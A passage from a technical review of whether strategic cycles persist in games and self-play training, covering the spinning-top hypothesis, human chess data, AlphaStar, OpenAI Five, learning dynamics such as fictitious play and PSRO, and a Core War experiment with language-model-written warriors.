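To test the hypothesis, Czarnecki and colleagues looked for the spinning top in nine games. Eight were small: tic-tac-toe, a reversed version in which completing a line loses, Connect Four, Hex on a 3×3 board, and Go and the wall-building game Quoridor, each on 3×3 and 4×4 boards. The ninth was StarCraft II, for which they used about 900 programs from the training of AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft player.

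Even tic-tac-toe has about 10^567 strategies that behave differently, so "Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" used a sample. The sample for each of the eight small games started with 2,000 players built from standard search programs. Some looked between zero and nine moves ahead, and others ran 10, 100 or 1,000 simulations before choosing a move. Every program was copied 50 times with different random seeds to add variety at each level. Of the 2,000 players, 900 tried to lose, so that the sample would include the very weak play at the bottom of the spinning top. After all the players had played each other and those with identical results were removed, roughly 1,000 remained per game.

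All nine games showed the expected shape. In 3×3 Go, for example, the largest clusters were at middling strength, and cluster size fell quickly among both weaker and stronger players, although the best players still formed a cluster of more than one.

Games that researchers had invented for study, including Blotto, the disc game and a purely transitive game, didn't have this shape. In Blotto, where players divide coins, the clusters kept growing towards the top because a strong player has to mix over more and more arrangements of the coins.

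Czarnecki and colleagues then ran a simple learner on each table. The learner kept a collection of players, starting with the weakest, and repeatedly replaced the oldest one with the weakest available player that beat the collection on average. With a small collection, it cycled in all the real games. With a collection above some critical size, it reached the best strategies in almost every experiment. One stored opponent was enough in the transitive game, but no collection was large enough in the disc game.

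The results are consistent across games, but the way the players were made could account for part of the narrow top. For programs that look a fixed number of moves ahead, the seed matters only when the search stops before the end of the game and the program has to pick a move at random. A game of tic-tac-toe lasts at most nine moves, so all 50 copies of a program that looks nine moves ahead play identically, and removing duplicates leaves one. The programs that search all the way to a loss also shrink to one player, while those that look only a few moves ahead remain varied. The players that run simulations use their seeds in every search, so their copies could still differ. But at least in the smallest games, the fixed-depth programs may have reduced the variety at both the top and bottom of the skill range.

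The full game of tic-tac-toe, by contrast, has a vast number of strategies that never lose, because there are many ways to respond to an opponent's blunders. All of these strategies would belong to the top cluster, but they would draw with each other and form no cycles, so they do not refute the hypothesis. They do show that a narrow top in a sample may not mean a narrow top in the full game.

Games with hidden information may be another exception. Czarnecki and colleagues also tested Kuhn poker, a simplified poker with three cards, and found a shape like Blotto's. A player who always bets the same way with the same cards gives information away, so good play requires mixing strategies at every level. The case for a narrow top is therefore stronger for games like chess, where both players see everything, than for poker.

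### Human games of chess and Xiangqi

Because search programs don't necessarily play like people, Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) repeated the analysis with human games in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*. They collected over a billion records from two chess websites, Lichess and the Free Internet Chess Server, and sampled 120,000 Lichess games from each month.

A person doesn't play one fixed strategy, and most pairs of people never meet. Sanjaya and colleagues therefore grouped players into narrow rating bands and treated each band as a strategy. Each cell in their table is one band's average score against another, over games with both colours. They then found the Nash clusters and counted the three-way cycles that passed through each band.

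Both measures peaked between ratings of 1300 and 1700 and fell on either side. The pattern appeared in each year from 2013 to 2020 and on both websites. The clusters were never much larger than 50 bands, and a learner like the one Czarnecki and colleagues used reached the top when it stored at least 50. Most players' ratings were also between 1300 and 1700. Sanjaya and colleagues suggest that people get stuck there because they have to learn to counter so many styles.

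The amount of data is impressive, but the method favours the conclusion. When the data had no games between two rating bands, Sanjaya and colleagues filled that cell of the table with the result the Elo formula predicts, and those predictions are perfectly transitive. Few people have very high or very low ratings, so empty cells are most likely there, and some of the narrowing at the ends comes from the formula. The cycles peaked at the ratings with the most players, where the table relied most on real results.

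A rating band also isn't much like a strategy, because it averages over thousands of people who play in different ways, and most differences in style should cancel out. Neighbouring bands are almost equal in strength, so a little luck can decide which comes out ahead and create a cycle that has nothing to do with style.

*JiangJun* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) applied the same method to Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, and again found a spinning top. Three-way cycles were most common among bands that won between 40% and 60% of the time on average. The study used just over 10,000 games, far fewer than were available for chess, and also filled empty cells with Elo predictions. It therefore adds evidence from a second game but has the same weakness, probably more severely.

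They also reported a cycle among three saved versions of a Xiangqi program trained by AlphaZero-style self-play. One version won 62% of its games against a second, which won 54% against a third, which won 63% against the first. These versions are actual strategies, unlike the rating bands. Each pair played at least 100 games. If they didn't play many more than that, the 54% is weak evidence, because a fair coin gives 54 or more heads in 100 tosses about a quarter of the time. If the cycle is real, self-play can produce cycles even in a board game with no hidden information.

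### The AlphaStar payoff table

The most detailed evidence about a large modern game comes from AlphaStar's training league, a collection of programs that learned by playing each other. *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (Marris, Gemp and Piliouras, 2023) analyses a table of results between 888 of these programs.

They divided the table into small games in which each side chooses between two programs, then classified a random sample. In the most common type, each side had one choice that was better whatever the other side did, as a clear difference in skill would produce. In a smaller but significant share, the best choices formed a cycle, because whatever one side chose, the other had a reply that made the first want to switch.

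To see how this changed during training, Marris and colleagues gave both sides the same program and drew an alternative for each side at random. Both sides usually did better by switching to their alternatives when the program came from early in training, and by keeping the original program when it came from late in training. Cyclic games were more common with a program from the middle. They conclude that this "broadly" supports the spinning top, but they present the result as clouds of points, without percentages, so it's hard to tell how much rarer cycles became.

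This is not an independent confirmation either, because Czarnecki and colleagues had used the same league. They warned that the table reflects how AlphaStar trained more than StarCraft II itself. Later programs learned to beat earlier ones, but the earlier ones never practised against later ones, so they look as if someone had designed them to lose. The last programs look hard to beat partly because training stopped before any others could learn to beat them.

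The classification also counts some games as cyclic even though the players can be ranked. Suppose program A wins 70% of its games against B, B wins 70% against C, and A wins only 60% against C. A is the best of the three and C the worst, but B does better than A against C. If one side chooses between A and B and the other between B and C, each side's best choice depends on the other's, and these best responses form a cycle.

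In this example the order of the players is clear, but the win rates don't fit the Elo formula, which would predict from the first two results that A wins 84% of its games against C. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* that this is typical of real games. They prove that Elo ratings can fail to recover the right order even in some simple games without cycles, and they get better predictions on real payoff tables with a different rating system. So even if Czarnecki and colleagues are right that skill decides most matches, Elo ratings may not measure it correctly.

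### How far the narrow top depends on the sample

There is also a reason to expect order among strong players that doesn't rely on these samples. In *The Almost Sure Evolution of Hierarchy Among Similar Competitors*, Cebra and Strang (2024) show that as competitors become more alike, their results tend towards a perfect hierarchy, provided that a small change in a competitor makes only a small change in its results. This is because a smoothly varying payoff is roughly linear over a small enough range, so there is a single direction of improvement. Selection often produces populations whose members are nearly the same, which could explain Cebra and Strang's observation that most real competitive systems are hierarchical even though most possible ones are not.

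That both supports and limits the case for skill. The disc game is cyclic by definition, but strategies from one short stretch of its rim can be ranked in a perfect order, so a researcher who sampled only that stretch would conclude that the game was transitive. The saved versions of a single program may resemble each other in the same way, which is another reason to test programs against opponents from separate training runs. Cebra and Strang mention that researchers have found cycles in Go by training programs to differ from each other as well as to play well.

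The theorem about communicative games proves that long cycles exist, using coded strategies that are clearly bad. It doesn't show that cycles become rare among strong strategies. The evidence for that claim comes from samples of search programs with different seeds, bands of human players and agents from one training league. None of the experiments froze the strongest player and trained new opponents solely to beat it.

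One such opponent can make the top cluster much larger. Suppose the table above gains a sixth strategy, Specialist, which beats Expert and loses to everything else. Specialist has the worst record of the six, but it creates a cycle in which Expert beats Rock, Rock beats Specialist and Specialist beats Expert. The new equilibrium is to play Expert a third of the time, Specialist a third of the time, and rock, paper and scissors a ninth of the time each. The top cluster grows from one strategy to five, with only Novice below it.

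This has happened in practice. Researchers have trained programs that beat superhuman Go programs but play poorly against almost anyone else. The ranking is still useful, however. Expert beats four of its five possible opponents, so a bet on it against a random opponent will usually win. The bet is much worse if the opponent could study Expert beforehand.

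## The case that the training method decides whether cycles persist

In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that always responds to its opponent's latest move can cycle forever. If both players instead respond to everything the other has played so far, the average of their moves approaches an equal mix of the three, which nobody can exploit. On the third view, cycling in training therefore comes from the learning rule as much as from the game. Memory, averaging or regularisation (a penalty on extreme strategies or large changes) can remove it without changing the payoffs.

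### The simplest orbit

Suppose one player chooses a number x, the other chooses y, and the second player pays the first player xy. If xy is negative, the first pays the second instead. The equilibrium is for both to choose 0, since neither can then gain by changing alone.

The familiar game of matching pennies has this structure. Each player shows heads or tails, and the first player wins a penny if the coins match and loses one if they don't. If x and y are the amounts by which each player's probability of heads exceeds one half, the first player wins 4xy pennies on average.

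Now let both players learn by small steps, each in the direction that would have raised its own payoff. Raising x by one unit earns the first player y, so it moves from x to x + hy, where h is a small step size. Raising y by one unit costs the second player x, so it moves from y to y − hx. The squared distance from equilibrium becomes

(x + hy)² + (y − hx)² = (1 + h²)(x² + y²)

because the two terms in xy cancel. The distance therefore grows at every step, wherever the players start. With h = 0.1, they go round the equilibrium once in about 63 steps, and after 100 steps they are about 1.64 times as far from it as they were at the beginning. Each player has moved in a sensible direction every time, given what the other was doing.

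*A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gidel, Berard and colleagues, 2018) shows that a small change to the procedure stops the outward spiral. If the players take turns, so that the second responds to the first player's new number instead of the old one, they still circle but stay within a fixed distance of (0, 0). With h = 0.1 and a start at x = 1 and y = 0, their distance from (0, 0) always stays between 0.97 and 1.03.

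### Learners that always come back

Gradient steps belong to a large family of learning rules that behave this way. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studies a method called "follow the regularised leader". The learner keeps a running total of what each action would have earned and favours the actions with the highest totals. A penalty on lopsided strategies keeps it from putting all its probability on the action currently in the lead. Different penalties produce well-known rules, including the replicator equation, which biologists use to model natural selection.

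Their main theorem applies to two-player zero-sum games with an equilibrium that gives every action some probability, as in rock-paper-scissors. From almost every starting point, the players' strategies return infinitely often to points arbitrarily close to where they began. This holds whichever penalty each player uses, even if the two penalties differ.

The proof combines two facts about the differences between the running totals. First, a cloud of starting points keeps the same volume as it moves, so it can't shrink to a single point. Second, a certain measure of distance from the equilibrium stays constant, so the differences can't grow without limit. A cloud that keeps its volume and stays inside a bounded region must eventually return to where it started.

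The theorem assumes continuous time, where steps are infinitely small. In the xy game, the learners would then circle the equilibrium at a constant distance. Programs take finite steps and can do worse. *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that learners of this kind with a fixed step size move away from such an equilibrium and towards the most extreme strategies.

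The game still matters. If its only equilibrium is a single action for each player, as in the game where the higher number wins, Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove that the same learners converge to it. In games between these extremes, the learners stop playing any actions that no equilibrium uses and then cycle among the rest. The learning rule therefore decides whether cycles persist only in games where equilibrium play involves more than one action.

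### Why the average settles when play does not

A player's regret is the difference between what the best single strategy would have earned over all the rounds so far and what the player earned. Many learning rules guarantee that regret per round shrinks towards zero. When both players in a zero-sum game use such rules, this guarantee determines the long-run average payoff.

The value of the game, v, is what the first player earns on average when both play an equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, v is 0. Suppose that after many rounds the first player has averaged U per round, the first player's average regret is at most a, and the second player's is at most b.

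- The first player's equilibrium strategy would have averaged at least v. The player cannot have missed out on more than a, so U is at least v − a.
- The second player's equilibrium strategy would have held the first player to v or less, so U is at most v + b.

As both regrets shrink, U must approach v, and the players' average strategies become safe. No fixed strategy could have averaged more than U + a against the second player's moves, and a fixed strategy gets the same average against those moves in sequence as against their overall mix. So no strategy can win more than v + a + b on average against that mix.

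When the players in the xy game take turns, their average position approaches the equilibrium, because positions on opposite sides of the orbit cancel. Their current position never does, and the payoff changes sign every quarter turn. Gidel and colleagues prove that when both players move at once, the average diverges along with the current position, because each lap is wider than the last.

Poker researchers have long had their programs take turns updating their strategies because it worked better in practice. Nan, Iyengar and colleagues (2025) explained part of the advantage in *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games*. They proved that when gradient learners take turns in games like rock-paper-scissors, their average strategies approach equilibrium at a rate of 1/T, where T is the number of steps, compared with a known rate of 1/√T when they update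 simultaneously.

This makes the long run easier to predict than the next game. Two learners with vanishing regret will break even over a long series of rock-paper-scissors, whatever they are playing now, but predicting the next game requires knowing where they are in the cycle.

A developer who keeps only the last version may keep a bad one. *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (Perolat, Munos and colleagues, 2020) points out that neural networks are hard to average. Blending the internal settings of a network that plays rock and one that plays paper doesn't generally produce a network that alternates between the two. The developer can instead store every version and draw one at random before each game, which takes memory but reproduces the average strategy exactly.

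### Fictitious play

George Brown proposed fictitious play in 1951. Each player counts how often the opponent has made each move and plays the best response to those frequencies. Julia Robinson proved in the same year that both players' average strategies converge to equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game.

The run below applies the rule to rock-paper-scissors. Both players start with rock, and each keeps its current move if that move ties for best. They always make the same move, so every round is a draw. The last column gives the exploitability of the average strategy so far.

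| Move | Times in a row | Rounds so far | Rock, paper, scissors so far | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 1 | 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 |
| Paper | 3 | 4 | 1, 3, 0 | 0.50 |
| Scissors | 6 | 10 | 1, 3, 6 | 0.30 |
| Rock | 9 | 19 | 10, 3, 6 | 0.21 |
| Paper | 12 | 31 | 10, 15, 6 | 0.16 |
| Scissors | 15 | 46 | 10, 15, 21 | 0.13 |
| Rock | 18 | 64 | 28, 15, 21 | 0.11 |

For example, after one rock and three papers, scissors would have earned 3 − 1 = 2 points and paper only 1, so both players switch to scissors.

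The players never stop cycling, and their current move always has an exploitability of 1. But each run of the same move is only three rounds longer than the one before, so it makes up a shrinking share of the history, and their average play approaches one third for each move. The exploitability of the average falls slowly, roughly as 0.8/√t, where t is the number of rounds, and takes about 6,700 rounds to get below 0.01.

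Robinson's guarantee also requires both players to follow the rule. An opponent who knows the rule and has seen the history can predict the learner's next move and win every round.

In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that fictitious play converges at a rate of 1/√t in every zero-sum game. Lazarsfeld and colleagues proved that it does in a broad class of games modelled on rock-paper-scissors, provided both players start the same way. But the conjecture is false for zero-sum games in general. Daskalakis and Pan found slower games in 2014, but only by breaking ties in whatever way delayed convergence most. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (2025) removed the need for such tie-breaking with a 10-by-10 game that has no ties after the first round, in which fictitious play converges no faster than 1/t^(1/3).

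In November 2026, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono proved in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* that there is no limit to how slowly fictitious play can converge. They built their games with the help of ChatGPT and Gemini, starting from rock-paper-scissors and adding moves in stages, and checked the proof in Lean. In one of these games, which has 76 moves per player, exploitability falls at a rate of 1/t^(1/8), so cutting it to a tenth takes 100 million times as many rounds. Fictitious play still converges in this game, as Robinson's theorem guarantees, but too slowly to be practical.

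The average strategy can also converge to a range of equilibria without ever settling on one of them, as Moon (2026) showed for certain games in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*. In one example, a player is equally safe choosing the first of two actions with any probability from 1/4 to 3/4. A forecaster could predict the long-run payoff in that game, but not the mix of actions.

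Outside zero-sum games, even the average can fail to converge. Lloyd Shapley showed this in the 1960s with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the winner gets 2 points, the loser gets 1, and both get 0 for a draw.

Suppose the first player begins with rock and the second with scissors. The second player would do better with paper, so it eventually switches. The first player then does better with scissors, the second with rock, and so on through all six combinations that aren't draws. Here the players stay on each combination longer than on the previous one, by a roughly constant factor. The latest run therefore always makes up a large part of the history, and the average over that history keeps swinging.

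The average payoff is also no longer fixed. At the equilibrium, where each player uses each strategy one third of the time, the two players would earn a combined average of 2 points per round, but while they cycle they earn 3.

### Policy-space response oracles

Fictitious play keeps every past move in its average, however bad it was. The double oracle method, which McMahan and colleagues introduced in 2003, keeps a list of strategies and works out afresh how much weight each should get. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, extended it to neural networks under the name policy-space response oracles, or PSRO. It is a form of population training with four steps:

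1. Play all the stored strategies against each other and record the results in a payoff table.
2. Compute a mix of the stored strategies from the table, for instance its Nash equilibrium.
3. Train a new strategy by trial and error against opponents drawn from that mix.
4. Add the new strategy to the collection and return to the first step.

The second step determines what kind of learner this is. If all the weight goes on the newest strategy, the procedure is iterated best response, which goes round in circles. Equal weights give fictitious play, and equilibrium weights give double oracle. Here is double oracle on rock-paper-scissors, starting with rock:

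| Stored strategies | Equilibrium among them | Best response | What it wins per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Rock | Paper | 1 |
| Rock, paper | Paper | Scissors | 1 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | One third each | Nothing does better | 0 |

Double oracle finishes after adding two strategies. Iterated best response would have returned to rock at this point, and fictitious play would need thousands of rounds to get close to the equilibrium. But double oracle's exploitability stays at 1 until it has found all three strategies, and then falls to 0.

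The example assumes perfect best responses. In a large game, a reinforcement learning program has to search for each one, and *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (2022) notes that this search takes a lot of data and is not guaranteed to find a good response. If the search had missed scissors, the procedure would have appeared finished, with paper as its answer.

The payoff table also takes a lot of computation to fill. With 100 strategies per player, it has 10,000 entries for two players and 100 million for four. Even for two players, *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) identifies the matches needed to fill the table as the method's main use of computing time.

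Double oracle can also have to work through an enormous number of strategies. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) uses a version of the number-naming game in which the higher number wins one point, or two points if it is higher by exactly one. The best response to 5 is 6, and the best response to 6 is 7, so double oracle climbs one number at a time. If each player picks a number by making 20 yes-or-no choices, there are over a million numbers to climb through. This game has no cycles, so a method that stops cycling can still be impractically slow. Zhang and Sandholm add that in practice, tens or hundreds of rounds have usually been enough to produce strong play, even in very large games.

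### Making the latest strategy settle

When current play keeps cycling, a developer can work around it by storing a collection of strategies. Other training rules make the latest strategy converge, which researchers call last-iterate convergence. The developer can then keep only the latest program.

One such rule is optimistic gradient descent, which Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *Training GANs with Optimism*, proposed for training image generators. (A GAN is a pair of neural networks, one of which produces fake images while the other tries to tell them from real ones.) In the xy game, the first player's step changes from x + hy to

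x + h(y + (y − y′))

where y′ is the opponent's previous number. The player assumes that y will change by the same amount again, and responds to where y is going instead of where it is. This is a good guess because the opponent is also learning in small, steady steps. The second player does the same with x.

With h = 0.1, players who start at a distance of 1 from equilibrium and take an ordinary first step are about 0.61 away after 100 steps, compared with 1.64 under the plain rule. Daskalakis and colleagues proved that the method works for all higher-dimensional games of the same form as xy. They also found that several popular fixes for ordinary gradient learning, including momentum and extra training for one of the two networks, made the cycles smaller but did not eliminate them.

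Perolat and colleagues instead used regularisation, adding a penalty to the reward for every round. A player loses points for deviating from a reference strategy and gains points when its opponent deviates, which keeps the game zero-sum. The learners that Mertikopoulos and colleagues studied are also regularised, but their penalty stays the same size while the running totals grow, so it gradually loses influence.

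Pulling the players towards a fixed reference point makes current play converge, but not to the exact equilibrium. In the xy game, suppose each step includes a pull of strength 0.1 towards x = 1 and y = 0. The players spiral inwards and stop about 0.1 from the true equilibrium. If that stopping point becomes the new reference and they start again, they stop about 0.01 away, and each further repetition makes the error about ten times smaller. Perolat and colleagues prove that repeated resetting of this kind reaches the exact equilibrium in a broad class of games that includes two-player zero-sum ones.

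Developers don't always move the reference. *NashDreamer* (2026) describes a widely used version of a related method, magnetic mirror descent, in which the reference stays fixed at choosing every action equally often. The exploitability of a program trained this way generally levels off above zero, however long training lasts. A program can therefore stop cycling and still have a weakness an opponent can exploit.

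Recent theory suggests that a stable latest strategy can also take longer to learn than a good average. *The Harder Path* (2026) considers players who see only their own payoffs. Over T rounds, their average strategies can approach equilibrium at a rate of 1/√T, but no learning rule can guarantee a rate better than 1/T^(1/4) for their latest strategies. Ignoring constant factors, guaranteeing an error of 0.01 takes 10,000 rounds for the average strategies and at least 100 million for the latest ones. This is because as an opponent gets close to equilibrium, all of a player's actions start to earn almost the same, so the player learns very little from its payoffs.

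It helps if players can also see what their opponents did. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) achieves a convergence rate of 1/√T for the latest strategy in this setting.

### Tuned self-play against elaborate methods

These results suggest testing whether a simple learner with enough regularisation does as well as more complicated methods in games where naive self-play should cycle. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, using five games with hidden information: a version of liar's dice, and two versions each of tic-tac-toe and 3×3 Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. The games are small enough to compute exploitability exactly, so the results don't depend on how well someone trained an attacker.

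Rudolph and colleagues compared seven algorithms. Three were general-purpose policy gradient methods, which make a network more likely to choose actions that worked well, with a bonus for varied choices and a limit on how much the network can change at once. The others included a neural version of fictitious play, a method based on the regret-minimising algorithms behind strong poker programs, and PSRO. They tried 50 settings for each algorithm on each game, then retrained the best five from scratch, for 7,000 runs in total.

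None of the four specialised methods outperformed the general-purpose ones. PSRO did badly in three of the five games, and neural fictitious play sometimes came close but usually trailed. Rudolph and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers may have dismissed the simple methods partly because they used too small a bonus for variety. If so, some of the cycling that people blamed on the games, or on self-play in general, came from setting that bonus too low.

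Rudolph and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment has limits. Four of the games are similar, and the researchers tested only one version of each specialised approach, although PSRO alone has dozens of variants. Every run stopped after 10 million steps, when preliminary tests suggested that all the methods were still improving. The researchers had also predicted the result before tuning the algorithms, though they published all the runs so that others could check. The study is good evidence that simple self-play can work in games with hidden information, but weaker evidence that it is the best choice.

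### More players and other payoffs

The strongest guarantees apply to two players with exactly opposed interests. Mertikopoulos and colleagues extended their recurrence theorem to networks of players in which each pair plays a zero-sum game, but most contests among three or more players don't divide into such pairs. *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019) points out that PSRO's usual guarantees fail in games that have more than two players or aren't zero-sum. Such a game may have several equilibria with different payoffs, and Lanctot and colleagues warn that a learner can become too specialised in one of them.

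Researchers have responded by changing the goal of training. *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers* (2021) replaces the Nash equilibrium with a correlated equilibrium, in which each player receives a recommended strategy from a shared random signal and nobody gains by ignoring the recommendation. This gives training a target in games with many players, but a program trained this way may do poorly against opponents who never received the signal.

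Neural networks weaken the guarantees even in two-player zero-sum games. The convergence proofs rely on a player's payoff changing in a simple way as it adjusts its strategy, as xy does with x. A network's payoff does not change this simply with its parameters, so a rule that provably converges in rock-paper-scissors may still cycle when used to train a large network.

Even a learning rule that always converged would leave the payoff matrix unchanged. Three developers could stop training at different points and release one program that plays rock, one that plays paper and one that plays scissors, and those programs would still beat each other in a cycle. Good training makes each program harder to exploit, but it makes matches between programs easier to forecast only if all their developers have used it.

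## Whether large self-play systems cycled in practice

The convergence proofs cover only small games and simple learners, so we need results from large systems to know whether they cycle. The three views imply different results. If cycles are pervasive, new versions of a program should keep losing to old ones, however the developers train them. If skill outweighs cycles, such losses should become rare as the programs get stronger. If cycling depends mainly on the training method, two methods should produce different amounts of it in the same game, even when the programs are equally strong.

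Few developers of large self-play systems have published enough to check whether their systems cycled. The most useful figures come from two 2019 AI systems that played video games and from a 2026 experiment in which a language model wrote the competing programs.

### AlphaStar's league

StarCraft II is a war game in which two players gather resources, build armies and fight, each seeing only what is near their own units. Each player chooses one of three races, with different units and strategies. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) describe the game as full of cyclic strategies and counter-strategies, and they designed AlphaStar's training to cope with them.

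AlphaStar first learned to imitate people, using 971,000 recorded games. It then trained for 44 days in a league, an elaborate form of population training. Twelve programs learned at the same time, and the league regularly stored frozen copies of them as extra opponents, almost 900 in all. The twelve programs were of three types:

- The three **main agents**, one for each race, were the ones DeepMind wanted to be good at the game. They never restarted.
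- The three **main exploiters** trained only to beat the main agents. When an exploiter won more than 70% of its games against all three, or ran out of time, the league stored a copy and reset the exploiter to the version that imitated people, so that it could look for a different weakness.
- The six **league exploiters** looked for strategies that beat everyone in the league. These strategies could have weaknesses of their own, because no program trained specially to beat them.

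A main agent played 35% of its games against the current main agents and 50% against stored players of all types. It played the other 15% against past main exploiters and any old main agents it could no longer beat.

The league favoured difficult stored opponents. If the agent beat an opponent with probability x, the chance of drawing that opponent was proportional to (1 − x)^p, where a larger p puts more weight on the hardest opponents. With p = 2, an opponent that the agent beats half the time comes up 25 times as often as one it beats 90% of the time, and one it always beats never comes up. Fictitious play weights all past opponents equally, which Vinyals and colleagues argued wastes games on opponents the agent already beats and lets the agent ignore a rare but effective counter-strategy.

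The researchers compared several ways of choosing opponents in smaller experiments, with one map, one race and main agents only. The last column shows how much each program forgot. To measure this, they took the program's lowest win rate against any past version at each point in training and averaged it over the run.

| Opponents during training | Elo rating | Win rate against the hardest past version |
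|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 1519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally | 1143 | 69% |
| Past versions, mostly the hard ones | 1273 | 70% |
| Half latest version, half hard past versions | 1540 | 71% |

The program that trained only against its latest version averaged a 46% win rate against at least one of its ancestors. If each version also beat the one before it, every losing record against an ancestor completes a cycle. Adding past opponents to the training raised the win rate to 71% but changed the rating by only 21 Elo points. The two programs played the same game at almost the same strength and differed only in their training opponents, so this is good evidence that the training method matters. Nobody could have told from the small difference in rating that one program kept forgetting how to beat its ancestors.

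Training only against past versions prevented forgetting too, but it produced much weaker programs for the same amount of training.

Training against their own past versions did not expose all of the main agents' weaknesses. When the researchers added main exploiters to the league, the main agents' rating rose from 1540 to 1693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1824. The researchers also measured how whole leagues did against other populations when each side played its best mix of programs. That score was 6% with main agents alone, 35% with main exploiters added, and 62% with league exploiters added as well.

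Training also penalised AlphaStar whenever its choices differed from those of the version that imitated people. In another of the smaller experiments, adding this penalty raised the rating from 1020 to 1400. The penalty resembles the regularisation that makes learning converge in small games, but the researchers reported its effect on strength, not on forgetting.

Vinyals and colleagues computed the Nash equilibrium among all the stored players in the full league at each stage of training. Almost all the weight went to recent players. For example, one version of a main agent entered the equilibrium on day 20 and left it five days later, when newer versions had overtaken it completely. The researchers concluded that the algorithm "does not cycle or regress".

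That conclusion is probably too strong because the older players never trained against the newer ones, as Czarnecki and colleagues warned. A better test used 17 programs that the researchers had trained to follow particular human strategies and kept out of the league. The main agents did better against these programs as training went on, so they were learning more than how to beat earlier versions of themselves.

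AlphaStar's final versions won 61 of 90 ranked games against people, and their ratings put them above 99.8% of ranked players. But they played under anonymous accounts, so opponents couldn't study them. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these games don't measure how easily someone could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly. Later, *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* gave exploiters specific goals and found that they were much better at spotting weaknesses than AlphaStar's, so an agent that survived AlphaStar's own exploiters might still have been easy to exploit.

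### OpenAI Five

Dota 2 is a game between two teams of five, each trying to destroy the other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI trained a program, OpenAI Five, to play all five members of a team. OpenAI's method was much simpler than DeepMind's and used no exploiters. The latest version of the program played itself in 80% of games and older versions in the other 20%.

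The older opponents were meant to prevent what OpenAI called "strategy collapse". A program that only has to beat the latest version of itself can win with a narrow set of strategies and lose its ability to counter others.

Berner and colleagues tracked OpenAI Five's progress with TrueSkill, a rating system similar to Elo, by playing each version against a fixed set of reference programs. The rating rose throughout the ten months of training. But experiments with AlphaStar show that a program can have a high rating and still lose to earlier versions of itself, so we can't tell from the rise whether OpenAI Five cycled.

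OpenAI Five beat the world champions 2–0 in April 2019. OpenAI then let the public play it online for four days to see whether people could find a strategy that reliably beat it. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games against 3,193 teams. That figure includes 3,140 games that the human team abandoned. Without those, it won 99.0% of 4,117 games. It lost 42 games to 29 teams, so at least one team beat it more than once.

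This is strong evidence that OpenAI Five had no easy-to-find weakness, but much weaker evidence that it had none at all, because four days of human experimenting is a far less thorough search than training a program specially to beat it. The games also used only 17 of Dota 2's 117 characters, which left people fewer strategies to try.

OpenAI later trained a second program, Rerun, from scratch with about a fifth of the computing power used for OpenAI Five. Rerun beat the final version of OpenAI Five in over 98% of games. Because the two programs came from separate training runs, this is a better test of progress than a program's win over an earlier version of itself. But a cycle requires at least three programs, so this result can't distinguish whether Rerun was stronger in general or only against OpenAI Five.

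### Core War and the Digital Red Queen

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) counted cycles directly, using programs that a language model wrote for the 1984 game Core War.

In Core War, programs called warriors fight inside a simulated computer. They share a circular memory of 8,000 cells, each holding one instruction, and take turns executing one instruction each. Any warrior can overwrite any cell, including its own code and its opponent's. The DAT instruction kills the process that executes it, so a warrior can win by placing a DAT in a cell its opponent is about to execute. Some warriors scatter DATs through the memory, some copy themselves to many places, and some scan for the enemy before attacking. A warrior can also start extra processes, and its opponent must kill all of them to win.

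The scoring rewards both surviving and eliminating others. A battle between N warriors awards N points, spread evenly over its length, and the warriors still alive at each moment share that moment's points. If one of two warriors dies halfway through, each earns half a point in the first half and the survivor earns one more in the second, for a final score of 1.5 to 0.5. Each result is an average over 20 battles with different starting positions.

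Digital Red Queen works in rounds:

1. Start with one warrior.
2. Search for a new warrior that scores as well as possible in a battle with earlier champions.
3. Store the best one as the new champion, never change it again, and return to the second step.

The language model, GPT-4.1 mini, writes the warriors in Redcode, the language of Core War. Its prompt contains a short Redcode manual and a request either to write a new warrior or to improve an existing one, but no battle results.

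The search sorts candidate warriors into a grid by how many processes they start and how much of the memory they use, which helps it avoid settling too early on one kind. A new warrior competes for a place only with the current occupant of its square. Warriors that would lose to the overall leader can therefore survive and serve as starting points for better ones. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the grid with a single square, the search found worse warriors, especially in later rounds.

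The history length, K, is the number of most recent champions that a new warrior has to face. With K = 1, it faces only the last champion, so the procedure approximates iterated best response, which cycles in rock-paper-scissors. The full version of the method used K = 10.

### Specialists and generalists

Kumar and colleagues first ran a single round of evolution against each of 294 warriors written by people. Of these, 283 lost to or tied with at least one evolved warrior. But a typical evolved warrior beat or tied only 27.9% of the human-written ones, because it had specialized in beating its training opponent.

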